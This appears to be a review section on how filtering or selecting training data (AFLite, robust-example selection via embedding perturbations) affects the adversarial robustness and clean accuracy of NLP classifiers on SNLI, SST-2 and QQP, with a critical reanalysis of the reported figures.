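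## Removing the easiest 90% of an inference dataset

Unlike the studies of difficulty scores, *Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) measured robustness as well as accuracy. It used SNLI, which has 550,000 training pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis that the classifier judges against it. The researchers discarded what they describe as 90% of the dataset, keeping the examples that were hardest to predict, and concluded that such filtering makes a classifier less robust.

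The dataset was filtered with AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which removes examples that a linear classifier can label correctly. A linear classifier only adds up weighted inputs, so if it can predict an example's label, a simple pattern is probably enough to identify that label.

### How AFLite selects examples

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced the algorithm to remove shortcuts from a set of pronoun questions, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI. They first fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of the data, which they did not use again. This network then turned each of the other pairs into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings stay fixed from then on, which keeps the method cheap, because only linear classifiers need training. With the SNLI settings, AFLite repeats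 four steps:

1. Choose 50,000 of the remaining pairs at random, train a linear classifier on their embeddings and have it label all the other pairs.
2. Do this 64 times with different random splits.
3. Give each pair a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of times the pair was outside the training split.
4. Remove the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, but none with a score below 0.75.

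The process stops when fewer than 10,000 pairs reach the threshold or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen size.

The hypothesis "A man smiles" follows from the premise "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand", and Le Bras and colleagues list this pair among those removed. In the first round about 495,000 pairs remain, so a given pair is outside the training split in roughly 58 of the 64 runs. If the classifiers label this one correctly in 56 of those runs (an invented count), its score is 56/58, or 0.97. That is above the threshold, so AFLite removes the pair once it ranks among the top 10,000. Le Bras and colleagues list among those kept the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" with the hypothesis "A man giving a speech", which SNLI labels as neither following nor contradicting. If the classifiers predict that label in nine of 58 runs, the score is 0.16 and the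 pair stays.

The scores change between rounds. In SNLI, for example, early classifiers learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, and AFLite first removes the pairs that fit this pattern. "Not" is then less predictive among the remaining pairs, and some that were easy in the first round become harder. The repeated rounds leave a harder dataset than a single round does. RoBERTa reached 62.6% on an AFLite dataset, compared with 72.1% on one of the same size that Le Bras and colleagues made by removing the most predictable pairs in one step with a single model.

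"Easy" has a narrower meaning here than in dataset cartography. Cartography measures a full network's confidence on the examples it is training on, while AFLite scores each example using linear classifiers that have not seen it. AFLite's scores also depend on the network that made the embeddings. When the filter used older word vectors instead of RoBERTa's embeddings, it kept 138,000 pairs, and RoBERTa scored 78.9% on them.

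AFLite does weaken shortcuts. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing (about 33%), yet RoBERTa scored 72.0% this way on the full SNLI and 70.4% after training on a random 92,000 pairs. It scored 48.5% on AFLite's 92,000 pairs. But the filter also removes clear examples of the task, such as the smiling man, and keeps pairs with doubtful labels, such as the speech at the podium. Human annotators matched the official label on 88.1% of the original evaluation pairs but only 77.8% of the filtered ones.

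### The comparison on SNLI

Gokhale and colleagues compared filtering with ordinary training and three other methods. The first added the MultiNLI training data. The second, augmentation, added copies of the SNLI pairs, randomly edited by replacing words with synonyms and by inserting, swapping or deleting words. The third, debiasing, trained the classifier alongside a model that used only known shortcuts, to make the main classifier less likely to learn them.

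The first measure of robustness was the number of queries that BAE, the attack that fills gaps with BERT's predictions, needed to fool the model. The second was average accuracy on six sets of transformed test pairs, with changes such as swapped characters, synonyms or random edits. These changes are the same for every model, whatever it answers, so the second measure shows how well a model handles altered text in general, not whether an attacker can find a damaging change.

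| Training method | Clean accuracy | Out-of-distribution accuracy | Accuracy on transformed pairs | BAE queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 89.6% | 61.74% | 79.65% | 53.56 |
| With MultiNLI | 87.8% | 63.30% | 80.00% | 54.44 |
| Augmentation | 87.2% | 63.14% | 79.97% | 55.06 |
| Debiasing | 81.8% | 63.37% | 80.07% | 54.82 |
| AFLite filtering | 62.6% | 65.75% | 64.25% | 51.13 |

Filtering gave the best out-of-distribution accuracy and the worst result on every other measure. The other three methods improved slightly on both robustness measures, though their gains on transformed pairs were all below half a point and could be noise.

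Filtering reduced robust accuracy less than it reduced clean accuracy. Gokhale and colleagues do not divide one by the other, but their averages give a ratio of robust to clean accuracy of 88.9% for the unfiltered model (79.65/89.6) and 102.6% for the filtered one (64.25/62.6). On these figures, the filtered model was no less accurate on the changed text than on the original.

A ratio above 100% is suspicious, however, because it means that misspellings and random edits made the task easier. The debiased model has the same problem on one transformation, where it scores 89.2% on the altered pairs and 81.8% on the clean ones. The table's columns probably describe different models or different test examples.

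### Where the SNLI figures come from

Le Bras and colleagues had already reported an accuracy of 62.6% for RoBERTa on filtered SNLI. They had filtered the evaluation pairs as well as the training pairs, so the test was unusually hard. The model trained on unfiltered data scored 89.6% on ordinary test pairs. The apparent fall of 27 points therefore reflects both a worse model and a harder test.

The out-of-distribution scores also match those of Le Bras and colleagues, except for one digit. Le Bras and colleagues used a milder filter that kept 182,000 pairs, about a third of SNLI. The robustness figures match those in a third source, Sachdeva's 2021 master's thesis, *We Need to Talk About Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*. Sachdeva, one of Gokhale's co-authors, trained BERT instead of RoBERTa on 92,000 filtered pairs, or 17% of SNLI. None of these sets is the 10% that Gokhale and colleagues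 describe.

The apparent trade-off on SNLI therefore combines the out-of-distribution accuracy of one network with the robustness of another, trained on half as many examples. Sachdeva also ran the same out-of-distribution tests on a model trained on the 92,000 filtered pairs. It averaged 42.3% on seven of the tests, compared with 68.4% for the RoBERTa model trained on 182,000 pairs. These averages exclude HANS, where the scoring may have differed. Sachdeva does not name the network that scored 42.3%, so part of the gap may be due to a difference in networks. But the comparison provides no evidence that the heavily filtered model gained out-of-distribution accuracy in exchange for its lost robustness.

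### The gain on HANS

Le Bras and colleagues included a size-matched control for the milder filter. The table shows their RoBERTa scores, as reproduced in Sachdeva's thesis, averaged within each group of tests.

| Training set | HANS | NLI Diagnostics | Stress tests | All ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 pairs | 46.1% | 62.0% | 77.1% | 61.7% |
| Random 182,000 | 30.0% | 61.8% | 73.3% | 55.7% |
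| AFLite's 182,000 | 59.6% | 62.0% | 76.9% | 65.8% |

The filtered set beat the random one by ten points on average, so the choice of examples mattered, not just their number. The gain over the full dataset comes entirely from HANS, which tests whether a model wrongly accepts a hypothesis because its words also appear in the premise. For example, "The lawyer near the judge slept" contains "The judge slept" word for word but does not imply it.

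Le Bras and colleagues scored only the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis does not follow. A model can do better on these by understanding the sentences or just by answering "follows" less often. They note that the filtered data contains many more neutral pairs, which could push a model towards answering "follows" less often. Results on the HANS pairs in which the hypothesis does follow would have shown whether this happened, but the paper does not report them. The results also varied a lot between training runs. On one of the three HANS tests, the filtered model averaged 38.5% with a standard deviation of 15.2 points over five runs.

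### Filtered and random sets of equal size

In the SNLI experiment, Gokhale and colleagues compared the filtered dataset only with the full one, so robustness could have fallen because of which pairs they kept or how few they kept. Sachdeva's thesis includes the control needed to distinguish these explanations. It also gives a second query count, which covers the queries made before BAE's first success.

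| BERT's training set | Accuracy on transformed pairs | BAE queries, as in Gokhale and colleagues | BAE queries before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 79.69% | 53.56 | 12.64 |
| Random 92,000 | 75.21% | 53.92 | 12.72 |
| 92,000 with augmentation | 79.90% | 55.06 | 14.01 |
| AFLite's 92,000 | 64.24% | 51.13 | 9.05 |

The filtered model lost 15.5 points on transformed pairs, while the model trained on the random sample lost 4.5. The other 11 points come from the choice of examples. Filtering also lowered both query counts, whereas reducing the size of the dataset alone had no visible effect on them.

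The control also changes the result for augmentation. Gokhale and colleagues' augmentation figures match those of a model trained on 92,000 examples, although they present augmentation as a case of more data helping. Augmentation gained 4.7 points on transformed pairs against a random set of that size, compared with 0.3 against the full dataset. Some of this gain comes from overlap between training and testing, since one of the six transformations uses the same kinds of random edits as the augmentation.

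We need BERT's clean accuracy on the same test to see how much of the filtered model's loss is a loss of clean accuracy. Another experiment in the thesis comes close to providing it. Sachdeva trained BERT on different amounts of "good" data, the pairs that AFLite keeps, and "bad" data, the pairs it removes. "Hard" and "easy" are clearer names, because Sachdeva's labels refer to shortcuts, not to whether the annotations are correct. Each cell below gives accuracy on unaltered pairs and the number of BAE queries before the first success.

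| Easy pairs in training | No hard pairs | 18,000 hard pairs | 90,000 hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not trained | 66.65% / 9.56 | 68.11% / 9.65 |
| 18,000 | 83.81% / 16.40 | 83.26% / 12.95 | 79.05% / 10.92 |
| 72,000 | 87.17% / 14.27 | 87.97% / 13.39 | 86.19% / 11.52 |
| 90,000 | 86.62% / 14.22 | 86.62% / 13.92 | 85.89% / 11.67 |

Sachdeva writes that these accuracies were measured on the hard part of the evaluation set, but they are much more consistent with the full set. On the hard part, Le Bras and colleagues measured 57.0% for BERT and 77.8% for human annotators, so BERT trained on 18,000 easy pairs is unlikely to reach 83.81% there. BERT trained on the mixture of 72,000 easy and 18,000 hard pairs scored 87.97%, close to the 87.6% that Le Bras and colleagues reported on the full evaluation set for BERT trained on a random sample of 92,000 pairs. The mixture and the random sample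 have nearly the same size and composition.

If that reading is right, filtering lowered clean accuracy by about 20 points and accuracy on transformed pairs by 11, compared with a random set of the same size. Dividing accuracy on transformed pairs by clean accuracy gives about 94% for the filtered model and 85% for the random one. This ratio favours weak models, because changing the text does not lower the score of a model that guesses. Subtracting the one-third accuracy expected from guessing from both scores lowers the ratios to 89% and 77%, which leaves the filtered model ahead. The filtered model's poor accuracy on transformed pairs therefore mostly reflects its poor accuracy on ordinary ones, and is not evidence that its answers change more easily.

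### What the query counts add

The BAE results are better evidence that filtering makes a model easier to fool, although they have problems too. By the first count, attacks on the filtered model needed 5% fewer queries than attacks on the model trained on the random set of equal size, but by the second they needed 29% fewer. Sachdeva describes the first count as an average number of queries but defines it with a formula for the share of attacks that succeed, which could never reach 53.

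It is also unclear how the second count treats pairs that the model gets wrong before any attack. If they enter the average as zeros, the fall in accuracy from 86.62% with 90,000 easy pairs to 68.11% with 90,000 hard ones would by itself reduce the score from 14.22 to about 11.2. The measured score was 9.65, so lost accuracy could explain more than half of the drop, but not all of it.

Adding hard pairs to easy ones avoids this problem. When Sachdeva added 90,000 hard pairs to 90,000 easy ones, accuracy hardly changed, from 86.62% to 85.89%, but the number of queries fell from 14.22 to 11.67. The training set had doubled, so a shortage of data cannot explain the fall. Hard pairs seem to make a model easier to fool, at least by this measure, possibly because doubtful labels leave it less confident and an attack then needs fewer edits to change its answer.

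Sachdeva's explanation is that many of the easy pairs differ by only a few words, so a model trained on all of them learns that such differences do not matter. Deleting them would remove this practice. If so, training on more easy pairs should help, but the model trained on 18,000 took more queries to fool (16.40) than the one trained on 90,000 (14.22). Sachdeva does not report the spread over repeated runs for this grid, so the smaller differences in it may be noise. For comparison, the models trained on 90,000 and 92,000 hard pairs, which should be almost identical, scored 9.65 and 9.05.

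Neither count shows how many pairs BAE caused the model to misclassify. A model that BAE fools quickly on half the pairs and never on the rest could score the same as one that it fools quickly on every pair. Accuracy under attack, together with clean accuracy on the same pairs, would show how many were misclassified because of the attack, but neither Gokhale and colleagues nor Sachdeva reports it.

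Sachdeva also tried turning the easy pairs into adversarial examples and mixing them with the hard ones, instead of discarding them. The attack needed 22.98 queries to first succeed against BERT trained on 92,000 pairs from this mixture, compared with 9.05 for BERT trained on the filtered set. However, the mixture included the output of an attack, and if that attack was BAE, the gain may not carry over to others. On transformed pairs, the model scored 74.28%, ten points above the filtered model but slightly below the random sample's 75.21%, so by this measure the adversarial examples only reversed the loss from filtering.

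### A gentler way to keep very little data

Pruning can remove even more of SNLI without much loss of clean accuracy. *A Proposal to Study "Is High Quality Data All We Need?"* (2022) chose pairs by a measure of data quality instead of predictability. RoBERTa trained on 15,000 selected pairs, less than 3% of the dataset, scored 88.95% on the SNLI evaluation set, compared with 89.64% with all the data and 81.69% with 15,000 random pairs. With 5,000 pairs, it scored 87.47% with the selected set and 36.77% with a random one, which is close to guessing.

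On two out-of-distribution evaluations, NLI Diagnostics and the stress tests, the model trained on 15,000 selected pairs averaged about two points lower than the model trained on the full dataset. The experiment did not include an adversarial attack, but it shows that AFLite's large loss of clean accuracy comes from the kind of pairs it keeps, and that testing such a subset could make it much easier to separate robustness from clean accuracy.

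### Question answering and digits

Gokhale and colleagues repeated the comparison on Natural Questions, which has the same kind of task as SQuAD. AFLite works only for classification, so they used a different rule. They split the data into ten parts and trained ten BERT models, each on nine of the parts, then had each model predict the answers for the remaining part from the passage without the question. They kept the 10% of examples on which these predictions were worst. This removes examples whose answers are easy to guess without the question, but it may also favour examples with odd or wrong answers.

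Every measure fell. The share of clean questions with an exactly correct answer dropped from 63.76% to 49.56%, the same share for transformed questions from 59.54% to 47.38%, and the average on six outside datasets from 32.91% to 21.38%. Dividing the transformed-question score by clean accuracy again gives a slightly higher ratio for the filtered model, 95.6% against 93.4%. An attack that changes word inflections needed 19.19 queries instead of 19.55, a difference too small to mean much. Training on five more datasets gave the best results on all these measures and raised the outside average to 42.69%. No model was trained on a random 10% for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the filtering rule and how much from losing 90% of the data.

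The digit experiment is the only one in the paper with a size-matched control. The models were trained on 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Filtering lowered clean accuracy from 98.40% to 95.27% and average accuracy on three other digit datasets from 45.96% to 33.65%. The filtered model was also less accurate under all ten attacks, which altered pixels instead of words. Augmentation and debiasing improved robustness and raised out-of-distribution accuracy to 53.15% and 68.66% respectively.

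Gokhale and colleagues then trained models on filtered and random sets of equal size, from 10% of the images upwards. On this task, the random sets gave better out-of-distribution accuracy. For robustness, they report only that it rises with out-of-distribution accuracy across the different sizes. Larger training sets could improve both, whichever images they contain, so this correlation does not show whether training on a filtered set makes a model less robust than training on a random set of the same size.

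### The concentric circles

Gokhale and colleagues begin their case against filtering with an artificial dataset of 10,000 points in a plane, with one class near the centre and the other on a ring around it. They gave a fifth of the points a shortcut by placing some of the inner class in a cluster on the right and some of the outer class in a cluster on the left. AFLite cut the data to 10% and removed both clusters. A linear classifier trained on what remained did worse out of distribution and under attack.

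A linear classifier on two coordinates can only draw a straight line, and no straight line separates a disc from the ring around it. Training makes this worse because it minimises log loss, which penalises low probabilities for the correct class. When the classes are equally large and the classifier ignores both coordinates, the slope of this loss in any direction is proportional to the distance between the classes' average positions in that direction. Without the clusters, both averages are at the centre, so the slope is zero. Log loss is convex for a linear classifier, so ignoring both coordinates is the best solution, and it gives each class a probability of one half at every point.

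This classifier could therefore do much better than guessing only by using the shortcut, which filtering removed. The filter also removed points from whole sectors of the circles, which may have left a misleading pattern in the remaining points.

Le Bras and colleagues had run a similar test with two kinds of classifier, adding artificial shortcut features to 75% of the points. Before filtering, a linear model scored between 74.3% and 83.5% on four versions of the data. After filtering, it scored between 50.7% and 53.4%, while a support vector machine with a curved boundary, which can learn the circles, scored between 70.7% and 90.7%. Gokhale and colleagues would have needed a model that can learn the task, as the support vector machine can here, to find out whether filtering harms robustness in that case.

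## Training only on examples that resist perturbation

Difficulty scores and AFLite select examples without reference to attacks, so their effect on robustness is a by-product. Zheng and colleagues selected for robustness directly. They scored each training example by how stable a model's prediction for it is under small changes to the input, trained BERT-base with standard training on the examples with the best or worst scores, and attacked the resulting classifiers with TextFooler.

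They ran these experiments on two datasets. SST-2 contains sentences and phrases from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. QQP contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the classifier must decide whether the two questions mean the same thing. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists 67,349 training examples for SST-2 and 363,846 for QQP.

### Perturbing word embeddings

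BERT first turns each word, or piece of a word, into an embedding. Searching for damaging word swaps for every training example in every epoch would take too long, so Zheng and colleagues perturbed the embeddings instead. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in this setting climbs the loss, despite its name. As Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, describe it, PGD takes a small perturbation δ and repeats this step:

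δₜ₊₁ = Π[δₜ + α g(δₜ) / ‖g(δₜ)‖], with g(δₜ) = ∇_δ L(f(X + δₜ), y)

Here X is the text's embeddings, f the classifier, y the true label and L the loss. The gradient g points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and α is the step length. If the perturbation grows longer than ε, the projection Π shrinks it to length ε.

Suppose a text's embedding has only two numbers, the current perturbation is (0.03, −0.04) and the gradient is (3, 4). The gradient has length 5, so a step of length 0.08 adds (0.048, 0.064) and gives (0.078, 0.024), which has length 0.082. If the maximum length is 0.06, the projection would scale this down to (0.057, 0.018).

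Zheng and colleagues started with a perturbation of magnitude 0.05, took eight steps of 0.08 and set no maximum, so they never needed the projection. If their steps have a fixed length, as in the formula, the perturbation's length still cannot exceed 0.05 + 8 × 0.08 = 0.69. The adversarial loss is the loss on the perturbed text.

The perturbed embeddings usually do not belong to any real words. Zhu and colleagues call an adversary that perturbs embeddings strictly stronger than one that edits text, because it can make changes that no word swap can. That is true only if it can also make the real swaps, and a synonym's embedding may be too far away to reach. PGD can also shift every word slightly, while TextFooler replaces a few words completely. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) mentions this mismatch as a suggested reason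 why adversarial training on embeddings has had limited success against real attacks. It was therefore not obvious that scores based on embeddings would predict resistance to TextFooler.

### Robust, non-robust and swing examples

Zheng and colleagues recorded every example's adversarial loss over ten epochs and calculated three scores, which resemble those of dataset cartography:

sensitivity: s = (1/E) Σ ℓₑ

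variability: v = √[(1/E) Σ (ℓₑ − s)²]

flip rate: the share of epochs in which the perturbation changes the predicted label

E is the number of epochs and ℓₑ is the adversarial loss in epoch e. For a classifier, ℓₑ is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true label of the perturbed text. The table shows the calculation for two invented phrases over five epochs, "a wonderful film" (positive) and "sincere to a fault" (negative).

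| Phrase | p after perturbation, epochs 1 to 5 | Adversarial loss | Sensitivity | Variability | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a wonderful film" | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.11, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |
| "sincere to a fault" | 0.20, 0.18, 0.22, 0.19, 0.21 | 1.61, 1.71, 1.51, 1.66, 1.56 | 1.61 | 0.07 | 1 |

Suppose the model gives each phrase's true label a probability of at least 0.95 in every epoch without the perturbation. Cartography would then class both phrases as easy, and only the perturbation reveals the difference.

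The data map for these scores has sensitivity on the horizontal axis and variability on the vertical axis. Robust examples are at the bottom left, with low sensitivity and low variability. Non-robust examples are at the bottom right, where the loss is high in every epoch. Swing examples are at the top, because their loss changes a lot between epochs. The loss has no upper limit, so a single epoch can dominate the average. If p falls to 0.01 in one epoch out of ten, that epoch adds 0.46 to the sensitivity.

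The map has no sharp boundaries between groups, and Zheng and colleagues trained on the 10%, 30% or 50% of the dataset that ranked highest for each group. At 50%, the three subsets must overlap, so the results for the swing subset are not independent of the results for the other two.

### Results for half the training data

The table shows the clean accuracy Zheng and colleagues measured, the accuracy under TextFooler on 1,000 test texts, and the approximate attack success rate calculated from the two.

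| Training data | SST-2, clean | SST-2, under attack | SST-2, attack success | QQP, clean | QQP, under attack | QQP, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.1% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 90.1% | 20.8% | 76.9% |
| Robust half | 91.1% | 23.9% | 73.8% | 75.5% | 28.7% | 62.0% |
| Swing half | 91.6% | 17.2% | 81.2% | 88.9% | 20.6% | 76.8% |
| Non-robust half | 93.1% | 4.7% | 95.0% | 86.2% | 18.3% | 78.8% |

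On SST-2, training on the robust half almost quadrupled accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by one point, a difference small enough to be chance. Training on the robust half gave accuracy two points lower on clean text and 19 points higher under attack than training on the non-robust half, which is the same size.

Accuracy without an attack fell much more on QQP. Out of 1,000 question pairs, the model trained on the robust half would classify about 79 more correctly under attack than the model trained on all the data, but 146 fewer without an attack. This loss is worse than it looks because 63% of QQP pairs are not duplicates, according to *GLUE* (2018), the benchmark that includes the dataset. If the test pairs have a similar mix, a classifier that always answers "not a duplicate" scores 63%. Training on the full dataset raised accuracy 27 points above that level, while training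 on the robust half raised it only 12.

This loss probably occurs because the robust pairs in QQP cover too little of the task. A phrase like "have a great time" in a film review teaches the model a word that also determines the label of many longer sentences. A pair of questions about unrelated subjects may be just as resistant to perturbation, but it does not teach the model how to judge two questions that differ in one important word. This is a guess, since Zheng and colleagues show examples from SST-2 only. A shortage of examples does not explain the loss, because the robust half of QQP contains about 182,000 pairs, more than five times as many examples as the robust half of SST-2, and the other two halves of QQP gave much better clean accuracy at the same size.

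Zheng and colleagues also trained on growing subsets, starting with the most robust examples. On SST-2, accuracy under attack rose from 9.9% with a tenth of the data to 11.5% with 30% and 23.9% with half. On QQP, it was 23.4%, 25.5% and 28.7% at the same subset sizes. Beyond about half the data, accuracy under attack levels off or falls, ending at 6.1% on the full SST-2 dataset and 20.8% on the full QQP dataset. Clean accuracy on QQP, however, rose by only 6.5 points as the robust subset grew from a tenth to half of the data, and by another 14.6 points with the full dataset. The examples that raise clean accuracy most on QQP are thus among those that reduce robustness.

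Selection does not save computation here, because Zheng and colleagues had to run PGD on the whole dataset to score it. Those perturbations could be used for adversarial training instead. In the same paper, the robust half of SST-2 gave 23.9% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 18.1% for adversarial training with PGD and 29.4% for FreeLB. On QQP, PGD reached 33.6% and FreeLB 36.4%, both with clean accuracy above 91%, so they beat the robust half on both accuracy under attack and clean accuracy.

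### Whether robust examples are the easy ones

These results suggest how pruning easy examples could make a classifier less robust. PGD searches for a perturbation that raises the loss, so an example's adversarial loss is normally at least as high as its ordinary loss. An example can therefore have low sensitivity only if it is also easy for the model without a perturbation. An easy example can still have high sensitivity, as "sincere to a fault" shows. A rule that discards the easiest examples will tend to discard robust ones, leaving a higher share of non-robust ones in the data.

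Zheng and colleagues describe most non-robust and swing examples as ambiguous and hard for people, and the wording of the examples mostly supports this. The most robust examples they list include "have a good time", "bright shining star" and "bad writing, bad direction and bad acting". The swing examples include "bittersweet", labelled positive, and a phrase about a secret agent decoder ring, labelled negative. However, some of the non-robust examples are clear, such as "painful, horrifying and oppressively tragic", which is labelled negative. A clear statement can still be easy to perturb, perhaps because the model relies on rare words in it.

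Removing the most robust examples made the classifier only slightly easier to attack, if at all. Training on the non-robust half, which leaves those examples out, lowered accuracy under attack by 1.4 points on SST-2 and 2.5 points on QQP compared with training on all the data. With 1,000 attacked texts, chance could explain both differences. Accuracy under attack on SST-2 was already too low to fall much, but on QQP it could have fallen further. Removing non-robust examples produced the large changes, so robust examples seem to help mainly when the model does not also train on non-robust ones.

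Zheng and colleagues report a more direct test in an appendix. They drew a second data map from the training loss on unperturbed examples and trained on halves of that map too. Its regions correspond to the easy, ambiguous and hard groups of dataset cartography, measured by loss instead of probability.

| Training data | SST-2, clean | SST-2, under attack | QQP, clean | QQP, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
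| All | 92.1% | 6.1% | 90.1% | 20.8% |
| Robust half | 91.1% | 23.9% | 75.5% | 28.7% |
| Easy half | 90.7% | 12.7% | 76.7% | 14.5% |
| Ambiguous half | 92.7% | 8.9% | 90.3% | 11.0% |
| Hard half | 92.4% | 4.8% | 89.0% | 11.2% |

On QQP, training on only the ambiguous or the hard half kept clean accuracy within about a point of the full dataset but almost halved accuracy under attack. Judged by clean accuracy alone, the easy pairs would have seemed redundant. The argument about easy examples predicts this loss. A similar loss did not appear on SST-2, where accuracy under attack was slightly higher with the ambiguous half than with the full dataset and slightly lower with the hard half.

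Keeping only the easy examples also failed to protect the QQP model. The easy and robust halves are the same size and gave almost the same clean accuracy on both datasets, but accuracy under attack was about twice as high with the robust half, at 23.9% against 12.7% on SST-2 and 28.7% against 14.5% on QQP. Low adversarial loss therefore reflects a property of the examples that low ordinary loss does not. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many examples the two halves share, so it is unclear how many robust examples a rule based on difficulty would remove.

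The two maps also differ in their smallest subsets. BERT trained on the hardest tenth of QQP, ranked by ordinary loss, scored 20.5% on clean pairs. A two-way classifier that is wrong four times out of five has learned the labels in reverse, so many of these examples are probably mislabelled. Training on the non-robust tenth gave 62.3%, about the same as always choosing the more common label, which suggests that wrong labels account for less of the adversarial loss on this dataset.

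### The missing random half

Neither map has a random half for comparison, so the difference between the robust half and the full dataset could be partly due to the smaller amount of data.

Halving the data is unlikely to have affected robustness much on SST-2. If it had made BERT more robust, training on any of the halves should have helped, but BERT scored slightly lower when trained on the non-robust or hard half than on the full dataset. Sachdeva's control on SNLI supports this, since training BERT on a random 17% of the pairs hardly changed the number of queries that BAE needed.

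The QQP results are less clear. Zheng and colleagues also split the data by sensitivity alone. The model trained on the least sensitive half had 24.7% accuracy under attack, and the one trained on the most sensitive half had 21.9%. The two halves should together make up the whole dataset, yet both models did slightly better than the model trained on all of it, which had 20.8%. Either a smaller training set helps a little on QQP, or the results vary by a few points between training runs. The tables don't include the spread between runs, which would settle this. A random half might therefore have closed part of the 7.9-point gap, but it would probably not have reproduced the loss of clean accuracy. In *Dataset Cartography*, training on a random third of SNLI lowered RoBERTa-large's clean accuracy by only 0.7 points, and half of QQP is about the same number of pairs.

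These extra splits also show that sensitivity matters more than variability on SST-2. The half with low sensitivity scored 21.0% under attack, close to the robust half's 23.9%, while the half with low variability scored only 5.8%. Low variability alone mixes robust examples with non-robust ones, whose loss is also steady. The half with the lowest flip rate scored 12.8% under attack on SST-2 and 21.4% on QQP. Selecting by flip rate reduced clean accuracy more than selecting by sensitivity did on SST-2, but less on QQP.

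### Confidence and label balance

The robust half may also make a model look harder to attack than it is. Training only on plain examples may push the model's confidences to extremes, which would hinder TextFooler's search as majority voting did in SAFER. Raina and colleagues showed how large this effect can be without any change in the training data. They took DeBERTa models trained on film reviews and divided the scores behind the probabilities by a temperature T:

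p(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

Here l_c is the model's raw score for category c. Suppose the raw scores for two categories are 4 and 0. At T = 1, the higher-scoring category has a probability of 0.982, which falls to 0.881 if a word swap reduces its score to 2. At T = 0.1, both probabilities are within about two parts in a billion of 1, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1. The attack then cannot detect that the swap helped, although the predicted label is the same at both temperatures.

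In their experiments, lowering the temperature raised accuracy from 17.82% to 54.35% under TextFooler, but only from 31.39% to 37.71% under BAE. When they set the temperature to fit a validation set and searched for attacks on this adjusted model, the original model's accuracy under TextFooler fell back to 17.82%. Zheng and colleagues did not make this adjustment, so some of the gain on both datasets could come from a weaker search for attacks.

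A model can fit examples with low ordinary loss at least as quickly as robust ones, so the model trained on the easy half should become about as confident as the one trained on the robust half. Its accuracy under attack was only half as high, which suggests that confidence doesn't explain the whole difference. Measuring each model's confidence, or repeating the attack after adjusting the temperature, would show how much of the remaining difference is real.

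Selecting for robustness may also change the balance of labels. In the appendix, nine of the ten robust examples are positive and all ten non-robust examples are negative, although 56% of the SST-2 training set is positive. These are extreme cases and may not represent the halves they come from. But if the balance does change, the model may come to favour one label, and attacks would have difficulty changing predictions of that label. No attack could change the output of a classifier that always predicted the same label. On SST-2, a clean accuracy of 91.1% rules out a strong preference of this kind.

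A preference for one answer is more plausible on QQP, where the robust half lost much of its clean accuracy. Replacing a word in one of two matching questions usually makes them less alike, so an attack can probably turn "duplicate" into "not a duplicate" more easily than the reverse. A model that answered "not a duplicate" more often would therefore be harder to attack, but it would also miss more true duplicates. Zheng and colleagues do not report the balance of labels in each half or the accuracy for each label, either of which would help test this explanation.

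### Other models, attacks and datasets

The experiments used BERT-base both to score the examples and as the final model, so they do not show whether a robust half chosen with BERT would help RoBERTa or DeBERTa. *Dataset Cartography* found that examples can move between groups when the map is made with a different architecture, and an adversarial map depends on one network's gradients as well as its predictions. Sensitivity may be partly a property of the text, since plain praise is unambiguous, but testing that requires a second model.

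Some independent evidence supports the idea that the choice of unaltered examples affects robustness. *Towards Adversarially Robust Text Classifiers by Learning to Reweight Clean Examples* (2022) took the less drastic approach of keeping the training examples and learning a weight for each one. The weights were chosen to reduce the loss on a validation set that mixed ordinary texts with adversarial versions of them. The paper reports that this made classifiers more robust without adversarial versions of the whole training set.

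For their selection experiments, Zheng and colleagues report accuracy under TextFooler only, although in the same paper they also use BERT-Attack and TextBugger to test their regularised training method on the full data. They do not include test sets from other sources, so the effect on out-of-distribution accuracy is unknown. For AG News, the appendix contains a data map but no models trained on its robust, swing or non-robust examples. AG News has longer texts and four topics instead of two labels, so such models could have shown whether the small loss of clean accuracy on SST-2 or the large one on QQP is more typical.

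## Predicting attack success from properties of the training set

While Zheng and colleagues scored individual examples, Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, measured whole training sets to test whether a set's properties predict how often attacks will succeed against a model fine-tuned on it. If they do, comparing those properties before and after pruning might predict how pruning will affect robustness.

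### Five hundred small training sets

Dang and colleagues drew 500 random training sets from nine public datasets: AG News, DBpedia, Yahoo Answers, Banking77 (queries from bank customers), tweets labelled by emoji, and two versions each of Amazon and Yelp reviews (one with several rating levels, one with just positive and negative). Each training set had 900 texts from a single dataset, and each dataset had one fixed test set of 100 texts. Banking77 and the tweets have many categories, which the researchers merged into 2, 4, 5, 10 or 14 larger ones to match the other datasets.

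They fine-tuned a model on each set, ran four attacks on it and averaged the attack success rates. TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS substitute words, while DeepWordBug misspells them, so a quarter of the average measures resistance to typing errors instead of synonyms.

They also calculated 13 features of each training set.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Class separation | Mean distance between classes, Fisher's discriminant ratio, Calinski-Harabasz index |
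| Clustering, ignoring the labels | Number of clusters, Davies-Bouldin index (how close and spread out the clusters are) |
| Tokens (words or pieces of words) | Average, minimum and maximum per text, number of unique tokens |
| Labels | Number of classes, skewness, kurtosis (how peaked the distribution is) |
| Simple model | Error rate of a small network that reads single characters |

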